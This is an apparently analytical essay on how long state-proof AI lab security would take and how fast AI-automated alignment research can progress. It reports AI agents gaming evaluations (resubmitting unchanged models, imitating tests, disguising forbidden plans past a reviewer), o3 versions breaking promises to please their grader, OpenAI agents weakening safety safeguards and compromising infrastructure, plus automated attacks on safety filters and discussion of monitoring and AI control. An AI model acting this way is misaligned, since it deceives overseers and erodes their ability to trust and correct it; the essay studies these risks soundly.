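As attackers improve, companies need more defences to reach both the lower and the higher security levels. RAND thought that only states could manage some of the attacks on its list. Cheap AI agents may let criminals carry out the ones that were limited by expertise, and a company would then need some of its SL4 defences just to stay at SL3. AI helps criminals much less with attacks that require physical access or the ability to threaten someone's family.

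RAND's experts disagreed about whether states have a ready supply of zero-days. Models that do original security research make an ample supply more likely. A cautious designer would therefore assume that any complex software has a vulnerability, and rely on isolation, small amounts of code, output caps and self-protecting chips. Several of these defenses take a long time to build, and leaving them out to save time becomes riskier as AI gets stronger.

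Encryption is a newer worry. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to it, though a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Eight technology companies urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which replaces the methods computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign software. The SL5 design depends on signed code and encrypted links throughout. A chip with a built-in outdated signature method could be expensive to replace, and a design not yet sent to the factory may have to change.

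Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and a developer has its newest model before anyone else. The developer can use it to look for flaws in its own systems, cut unnecessary code and read far more activity logs than people could. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development work, with AI analysing them for threats, by 1 January 2027. OpenAI plans to support defenders outside the company as well.

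Security testing may speed up most. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with the best human submissions to its bug bounties. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Filters on a chatbot are easier to attack repeatedly than a guarded building, so the result may not apply to every part of SL5. But it suggests that a security team could test a software defence, repair it and test it again within a week.

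AI can also repair and rewrite software faster than seemed plausible until recently, but it can't vet employees' relatives or pour concrete walls. SL5 can't be finished until its slowest essential part is, so AI could get most of the SL5 software done a year earlier without SL5 itself being finished any sooner. AI should help more with SL3 and SL4, where software is a larger share of the work.

Defenders also lose their head start once attackers get models as good as the ones defenders use now, whether by stealing them or by waiting for comparable models to become available. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

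### How long protection has to hold

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best public ones by some months. Someone who steals a model therefore mainly gains the time until a free one catches up. In August 2026, ai.rud.is judged one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to be as capable as Mythos 5, about four months after Mythos Preview had appeared. That is one person's opinion, and four months is probably near the short end of the range.

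If the lag is eight months, a theft that takes six months to complete gives the thief a two-month advantage, compared with eight months for a theft on the first day. Security that only slows a state down therefore helps a good deal. A limit of 8 kilobytes a second on outgoing data would protect a compressed copy of the weights for two years. If the copy has to stay safe for only eight months, the limit could rise to about 24 kilobytes a second, which leaves room for three times as much useful work.

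The required odds also change. If the risk of theft is steady, a defence with an 85% chance of holding for two years has about a 95% chance of holding for eight months, while one with an 85% chance over eight months has only about a 61% chance over two years. The eight-month standard is enough to protect one model but not a company's lead, because the company will have a newer model by the time the old one loses its value, and an intruder who is still inside can take that one too.

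Several things could make stolen weights keep their value for longer. Open models trail the best internal models by more than they trail the best public ones, and Anthropic intends to keep Model 2 to itself. Defences against distillation will widen the gap to the extent that makers of open models rely on it. Anthropic already shortens and paraphrases some of the reasoning its models show to customers, though it describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". The gap will also widen if AI speeds up research more inside the leading companies than elsewhere.

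An automated AI researcher would be the most important exception. A thief could immediately use it to develop a better successor, and would still have that successor when a free model caught up with the stolen one. Eight months of protection could be far too little for such a model, and even the two years in the definition of state-proof security might not be enough.

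## What experiments show about the pace of alignment research

People who argue for putting security first often assume that alignment research cannot mature before very capable AI arrives. Until recently people could only argue about this. In 2026 several teams let AI agents do alignment research and measured the results, and others tested how well AI models judge research.

### Dates people have put on alignment

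In July 2023 OpenAI set itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It called the effort Superalignment, put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

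OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it. The team ended too early to show whether four years would have been enough. A deadline for solving alignment depends on staff and computing power, which a company can withdraw at any time. Superalignment was also supposed to rely on an automated AI researcher for much of the work, but OpenAI's target for building one is now March 2028, eight months after the project was due to finish.

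In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn complained that he could find no adequate public plan for short timelines. He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumed that alignment researchers would make no major breakthrough in the next two to three years and would only improve their existing tools.

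Hobbhahn's first minimum aim was for the company to reach at least SL4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher. His second was that the first AI to greatly speed up research not be successfully "scheming" (secretly pursuing aims its developers do not share). He hoped that, if the company achieved both, this AI could fit a century of human safety research into less than a year. Hobbhahn therefore accepts that human researchers will probably not finish in time, and he wants enough security and alignment work, rather than security alone, to hand the rest to AI safely.

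One informal supposition in the field is that solving alignment would take one to three years with AI that speeds up research 10 to 30 times, or 10 to 90 years at today's human pace. Nobody has derived these figures from data. The argument also depends on the leading company spending those years on alignment, which a company in a close race probably would not do. At the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI today, even ten years of work would take almost six years.

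### Known failures in small models

Early in 2026, researchers began to automate the part of alignment research whose results can be scored. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias with little human help. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) described giving agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The team included Leike, who was by then at Anthropic.

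A score for that problem was easy to define. It is 1 if the strong model does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Nine agents working in parallel did better than the human researchers, reaching 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most thorough experiment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers.

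For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code, but they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

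The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on each of three to five tests:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If training raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 85%, it has closed 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions across tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a method scores zero if it leaves even one test score unimproved. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

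The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a further test that the agents did not know about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the result depends on having several good tests of the same failure.

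### How far the comparison with people goes

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people.

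The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing its results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas.

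Comparing costs is more informative. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the small models. That is less than the $1,200 one person costs for eight hours. A company can therefore afford to try many methods that no team of people would have time for.

Thirty runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the human literature, so this result does not show that human research is unnecessary. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that builds on earlier published work. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, its score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they did this only once.

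The last part of the experiment was closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

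Both scores cover only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some training on alignment data. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which matters because developers usually train a model much more before releasing it.

### How much research AI finishes alone

OpenAI's records cover ordinary research work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. In October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those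 that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI published these figures in November and warned that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent.

In Hobbhahn's timeline, AI reliably does eight-hour machine-learning tasks in 2026. A 35% success rate falls short of that, so progress on this measure is slower than he expected, though his forecast concerned engineering and OpenAI's figures cover research work more broadly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar gap. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed, and 41 times as long as those Google's managed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities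 are improving rapidly*, by METR staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

People still make the decisions at OpenAI. In September the company reported that planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed had needed at least one human intervention. Its tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and staff who moved from other areas. The tally is a proxy for effort and does not measure how much the extra work achieved.

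### Choosing what to study

AI agents that do research quickly are much less useful if they choose the wrong research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

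The test is small, and each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%, which seems to leave only about four correct answers among the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

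Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The experts were not very consistent either. Their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them talk in pairs and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. It reached 77% only after pairs of proposals with similar scores were also dropped. A developer who wanted to train a model's research judgement would need many such judgements, and people disagree about most of the close cases.

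Tests outside AI safety point the same way:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on papers up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same problems as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated their presentation nearly as highly as that of the human papers, but thought them much less likely to succeed.
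- *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to propose small experiments that would follow up a new paper. They were better at proposing experiments than at judging their own proposals, and a team of agents did no better on average than one.
- *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models approved about 65% of the proposals that experts considered unsound.

*SoundnessBench* found that models approved 65% of unsound proposals and 91% of sound ones. If one proposal in five were sound, filtering with these models would raise that share only to about one in four. With a harsher prompt, the models rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals, but their overall accuracy improved only modestly, presumably because they also rejected many sound ones.

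Poor judgement matters less when trying something takes little time. Chen and colleagues' agents lost little by trying bad ideas because a test exposed each one within about an hour. Poor judgement matters much more if a project takes six months, or if nobody can tell afterwards whether it worked.

### Models that follow their grader

A model may score well on an alignment test because it does what its developers want, or because it does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

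Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by giving models false beliefs about both. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

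The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a grader rewards the successes. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore higher when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task than when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one.

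These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the result does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also weaker on some tasks, and the invented documents made the early version more honest whichever set it had read, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. But when Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

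The finding makes Chen and colleagues' results less encouraging. Their agents showed that training can quickly improve test scores. The hidden test and Petri guard against improvements that are specific to the tests, but not against a model that can work out what any examiner wants. Models with a few billion weights probably can't do this well, but more capable models can, and some already reason about their graders without being asked. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, so test scores may become both easier to raise and less informative.

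Still, Højmark and colleagues also developed a way to measure this kind of reward-seeking. Researchers could now give an agent a score to improve, which they couldn't do before, at least for the kinds of tasks the method covers. Work that nobody can measure today may be measurable next year, and new measures may be the most valuable thing human researchers can produce for automated ones. The time it takes to invent a measure is much harder to predict than the time an agent takes to use it.

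### Why unmeasured work is hard to speed up

Chen and colleagues' agents were fast because a computer could check within about an hour whether an idea had worked. If an expert had needed a day to judge each attempt, 150 attempts would have taken 150 working days, however quickly the agents produced them.

The effect of such checks is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of a project's time that goes to checks only people can do, at their present speed, and let AI do everything else *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

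1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*) / *s*)

| Share of time spent on human checks | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A 30-fold speed-up, the top of the range in the one-to-three-year supposition, is impossible if human checks take more than about 3% of the time. Even a 10-fold speed-up requires them to take less than 10%. Assurance research probably needs far more checking than that, because much of it is deciding whether an argument is right.

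AI could do some of the checking too. This works well in mathematics, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof, no matter who wrote it. No comparable procedure exists for the claim that a model will behave well in untested situations. An AI that checks such a claim has to use its own judgement, and someone then has to establish that its judgement is good.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how alignment research could go wrong even if the AIs doing it have no bad intentions. They could fail to find a solution, but people would at least know that. Or they could produce convincing work with a systematic error that neither they nor the people checking it notice. The company would then go ahead with a misaligned system, confident that it was aligned. Faster research makes this outcome more likely if it produces convincing results faster than anyone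 can examine them.

### Why AI researchers need checking

AI agents doing research sometimes cheat, even on measurable work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In some, it made training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

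That is only partly reassuring, because the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and the monitor that reviewed their records was another copy of Opus 4.8. A more capable agent that aimed mainly for a high score could manipulate the evaluation itself. Something similar has already happened outside an experiment. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

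Reward-seeking would be especially harmful in an AI that does alignment research, because the AI would aim for results its supervisors approve of. Those are mostly the right results when a problem has a good test, but if supervisors can only judge how persuasive a paper is, the AI may produce persuasive papers whether or not they are correct. Brundage's suggestion that AI can do much of the safety work later is therefore well founded for problems with good tests but speculative for the rest.

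### What security restrictions cost

Strict security slows safety research by limiting access to the newest models, and OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives a rough idea of how much. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

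On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early signs that the model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI. Researchers moved about 85% of that capacity to other models.

These figures cover training runs without separating out safety research, and they describe the first week after a change, when people had not yet adapted. A two-week pause matters little in a two-year project, but losing more than half of the work on the newest model would be serious if it lasted. Switching to another model does not help a researcher who needs to know how the newest one behaves.

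Strict security would slow some kinds of alignment research more than others. Fixes for known failures need little access to secret models, since Chen and colleagues developed theirs on small models that anyone can download and then showed that they worked on larger ones. But if an AI agent does the research, and only the company's best-protected model is good enough for the job, that work also has to move inside the secure network. Strict security would have a greater effect on studies of scheming, or of how a new model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, because these studies need the newest model itself and are already the furthest behind.

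### Which alignment results have a date

Lead times for alignment research vary at least as much as those for the parts of SL5. Entries marked "Estimate" are judgements based on the experiments above.

| Result | Lead time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Method that reduces a known failure in a small model | Up to 2 days of automated search | Good tests, which someone has to have built |
| Similar fix in a released model | Months (estimate) | Later training, wider testing and the release schedule |
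| First version of monitoring for AI agents inside a company | Months (estimate) | Data, tuning and false alarms |
| Reliable test for a new kind of failure | Unpredictable | A research idea |
| Good evidence that a very capable model is not scheming | No credible date | Models can recognise tests |
| Assurance for systems more capable than people | No credible date | Nobody knows how to check the work |

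The monitoring entry, which Hobbhahn gave high priority in 2025, covers work that helps even if a model cannot be trusted. In one version, other AI models read an agent's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious. This works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the agent is doing. He thought companies should accept twice the cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times the cost for high-stakes ones, to keep the reasoning readable and accurate.

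The other version, called AI control, assumes that the model is scheming and tries to limit what it can do. Researchers test it by having one team design the safeguards and another try to get past them. Both approaches need only better versions of existing tools, so they could be ready before a 2027 deadline. How well they would hold up against a much more capable model is uncertain, because the attacking team can only be as good as today's people and models.

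Alignment research can therefore mature in time to address known failures, because agents do in two days what used to take people months of trial and error. The evidence does not support any date for assurance. OpenAI once set a date of July 2027, but it no longer has the team that set it, and it does not have the automated researcher that the plan depended on.

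## What fast projects show about shortening security work

Most estimates of the lead time for SL5 date from before AI could do much of the work. In 2026, software engineers used AI to finish some very large projects in days or months instead of years, and there are records of fast projects in other fields too. These cases help show which parts of a security programme could go faster. The sample is biased in favour of fast work, though, because people mostly write about fast projects that succeeded, and some of the writers sell the tools.

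### Two large programs rewritten with AI

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. He was the only engineer, and the AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

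Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The first full translation did not work at all. Claude then repaired it until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

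The new version reached users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 17 June, 45 days after the port began. Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy of the tool in July. By then Sumner's team had fixed 19 known faults that the port had introduced and finished 11 rounds of AI security review. The lead time, counted until the software worked in practice, was therefore still only about six weeks.

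GitHub's port was larger and slower. The company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub merged the work in 128 changes, with human review, while it kept releasing new versions. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub, who led the project, said it took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

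GitHub advertised the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. It also notes that no human read all of the new code. That may be acceptable for a programming assistant, but an SL5 enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and a company worried about sabotage by its own AI would want more than another AI's approval.

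AI is unusually well suited to rewriting software because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex adds that agents still tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Much of the software for SL5 has no old version to copy, because engineers have to redesign research work for an isolated network. Ordinary tests also check only that software works for honest users, so they don't show whether it can withstand an attacker.

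Van Deursen reports in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* that Microsoft has a more ambitious target. A job advertisement described replacing the company's C and C++ code by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. Van Deursen thinks it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers to modernise millions of lines in months. Sumner's 11-day project was faster than Microsoft's target rate, but he had written the first version of Bun himself and had an excellent set of tests, a combination that few old systems have.

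### What a memory-safe language fixes

In languages such as C, C++ and Zig, a programming mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker can often use such a mistake to take control of the program. Rust's compiler rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs.

Writing code in Rust greatly reduces memory flaws. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) estimates that Google's Android code has about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of C and C++. Google had found only one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. In 2025, memory flaws fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Google achieved this over several years, mainly by writing new code in safer languages. Ports like Sumner's suggest that a company could now replace much of its old code too.

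But over 80% of Android's vulnerabilities at that time were of other kinds. A perfectly memory-safe program will still give model weights to someone with a stolen password if the password's owner is allowed to have them. Rust also doesn't protect against a bribed employee or a chip that was tampered with in the factory.

Ports also leave some code unsafe. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. GitHub's port is even weaker evidence about security, because the old code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, and GitHub wanted speed and easier integration with other software.

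### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI now finds software flaws very quickly. Claude found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The effect is visible across the industry. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos Preview.

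Repair is much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The figures from Anthropic's search of open-source projects show the gap:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the same dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The share of flaws that had been fixed doubled in about five months, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled.

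*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a bleaker count of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a repair. Most of the 37,966 findings were also still unchecked. Outside firms had examined 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them valid, which is weak evidence about the rest.

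Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic now sends some projects unreviewed reports if they ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

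Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen, who runs a small project that does this, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. An AI company repairing its own software should do better than Anthropic's open-source figures suggest, because it can assign staff to the work instead of waiting for volunteers. But it also depends on a lot of outside code, and if its network is isolated, each repair has to come in through the controlled entrance.

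### Proving that software is correct

A machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification can show, within limits, that no flaws are left, which a search can't do no matter how many flaws it finds.

The best-known example in security is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) that keeps programs isolated from one another. In 2009 its developers finished a proof covering about 8,700 lines of C, which took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI is now good at writing machine-checked proofs, so they should take much less labor. Isolation software and the devices at the edge of an enclave are small enough to be sensible places to start.

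A proof covers only what its authors put in the specification. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked as documented. In 2018, researchers showed with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks that many common processors leaked secrets through the timing of their operations. A software proof that ignores timing gives no protection against such leaks. People still have to judge what the specification should cover, for much the same reason that alignment researchers struggle to say what a test should measure.

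Proofs about hardware may matter more for the schedule, because finding a mistake before manufacture can save the months needed to make a corrected chip. Chip makers have long used such proofs for arithmetic circuits, partly because a division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million in 1994.

### How long buildings, chips and clearances take

The fastest well-known AI data centre project is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where xAI installed 100,000 NVIDIA chips in 122 days in 2024. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that such a system would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working. xAI saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for electricity. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, construction started in mid-2024 and the first part was running about 15 months later. Neither project is evidence of how fast anyone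 can build a shielded SL5 site with vetted suppliers.

Untrustworthy builders can delay a secure government building by years. The United States began a new embassy in Moscow in 1979, using Soviet workers and Soviet-made parts. It stopped work in 1985 because the structure was full of listening devices, and the building did not open until 2000, after American workers had rebuilt the top floors. This is an extreme case. A small secure room might take about a year, including approval of the plans before construction, and the government can approve temporary facilities for short missions much sooner.

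Google designed, made and installed its first AI accelerator, the TPU, in 15 months, which is very fast for a new chip. But the first TPU only ran already trained models, used an older manufacturing process and did not need protection from its host computer. An SL5 accelerator that can train the largest models is a much harder project.

The US government's long-standing goal for the fastest 90% of Top Secret clearance cases is 114 days from application to decision. In late 2024, the fastest 90% took about eight months on average. In 2018, when the backlog peaked at around 725,000 investigations of all kinds, they took well over a year. The government can grant an interim clearance within weeks, but only by letting someone start work before the investigation is complete.

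| Step | Fast case or official goal | More typical time |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 122 days, in an existing building | 1–3 years, or longer if power is late (estimate) |
| Secure government facility | Days for a temporary one (estimate) | About a year for a small one (estimate) |
| New accelerator | 15 months | 2–4 years (estimate) |
| Top Secret clearance | 114 days | About 8 months in late 2024 |

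A programme that has to complete every step may not be fast even if separate projects have completed individual steps quickly. xAI could buy chips that already existed, and Google could put its new chip into data centres it already had.

### Why faster software may not move the finish date

Engineers call the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project its critical path. Suppose a security programme needs only new software, vetted staff and new chips, and can start on all three at once. The numbers below are illustrative.

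| Plan | Software | Vetting | New chips | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Software in half the time | 3 months | 12 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Software and vetting in half the time | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months | 30 months |
| Chips in two thirds of the time | 6 months | 12 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| No new chips | 6 months | 12 months | None | 12 months |

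Halving the software time doesn't bring full protection any sooner, because the company still has to wait for the chips. It could even start the software two years late without delaying full protection, but that would be unwise, since better software gives some protection in the meantime.

AI can still bring the date forward if it speeds up work on the critical path. Suppose the 30 months for chips include 18 for design and checking, 6 for manufacture and 6 for installation. If AI halves the time for design and checking, the chips are ready after 21 months. Or suppose engineers need another 4 months to test the whole system once the chips are in place. The original programme then takes 34 months, and halving the testing time saves 2 months.

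The largest time saving in the table comes from doing without new chips. Fast software work could make that more realistic. For example, a company could rewrite its model's operations so that an attacker can't combine them to leak the weights from existing chips. The difficult part is making sure the result would still stop a state. A plan that is ready after 12 months but stops only criminals does not shorten the lead time of state-proof security.

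### Whether security could repeat the vaccine record

Brundage hoped that security work might be finished sooner than experts estimate, as the COVID vaccines were. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the fastest before then, had taken about four years.

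Much of the science behind the Covid-19 vaccines existed before the pandemic. Researchers had spent years on messenger RNA, the molecule that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use to carry instructions to cells. They had also learned from work on related coronaviruses which part of the virus to target and how to keep it in the right shape. The official US forecast in early 2020 was 12 to 18 months, so the programme beat the timelines of earlier vaccines by much more than it beat the estimates of people who knew the existing research.

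Some parts of security can also build on earlier work. Governments have built shielded rooms and isolated networks for decades, and RAND thinks a site that only runs finished models needs nothing new. Self-protecting accelerators are less developed. The search for an HIV vaccine shows that urgency and money don't guarantee success when the science is missing. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but four decades later none was in use.

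Vaccine makers also saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. They made doses before they knew whether the trials would succeed, and governments paid for many of those doses in advance. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, spent well over $10 billion and backed several vaccines in case some failed.

Running steps in parallel carries over well to AI security work. A government could pay for two accelerator designs at once, reserve factory capacity before either is finished, and begin vetting staff before their building exists. In Nevo's plan for secure data centres, construction waits until prototypes succeed. A crash programme could start earlier on the groundwork, power supply and outer walls, accepting that it might have to rebuild some of them. Public money is particularly useful here because no company wants to pay for a building it may have to tear out while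 its competitors spend the same money on training.

The comparison is weakest for testing. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people in its trial, and the difference between the vaccine and the placebo was obvious after 170 of them had caught COVID. Infections were so common that the trial reached that number within months. Nobody can run such a trial against a top-priority state operation, so a crash programme would speed up building SL5 much more than testing it.

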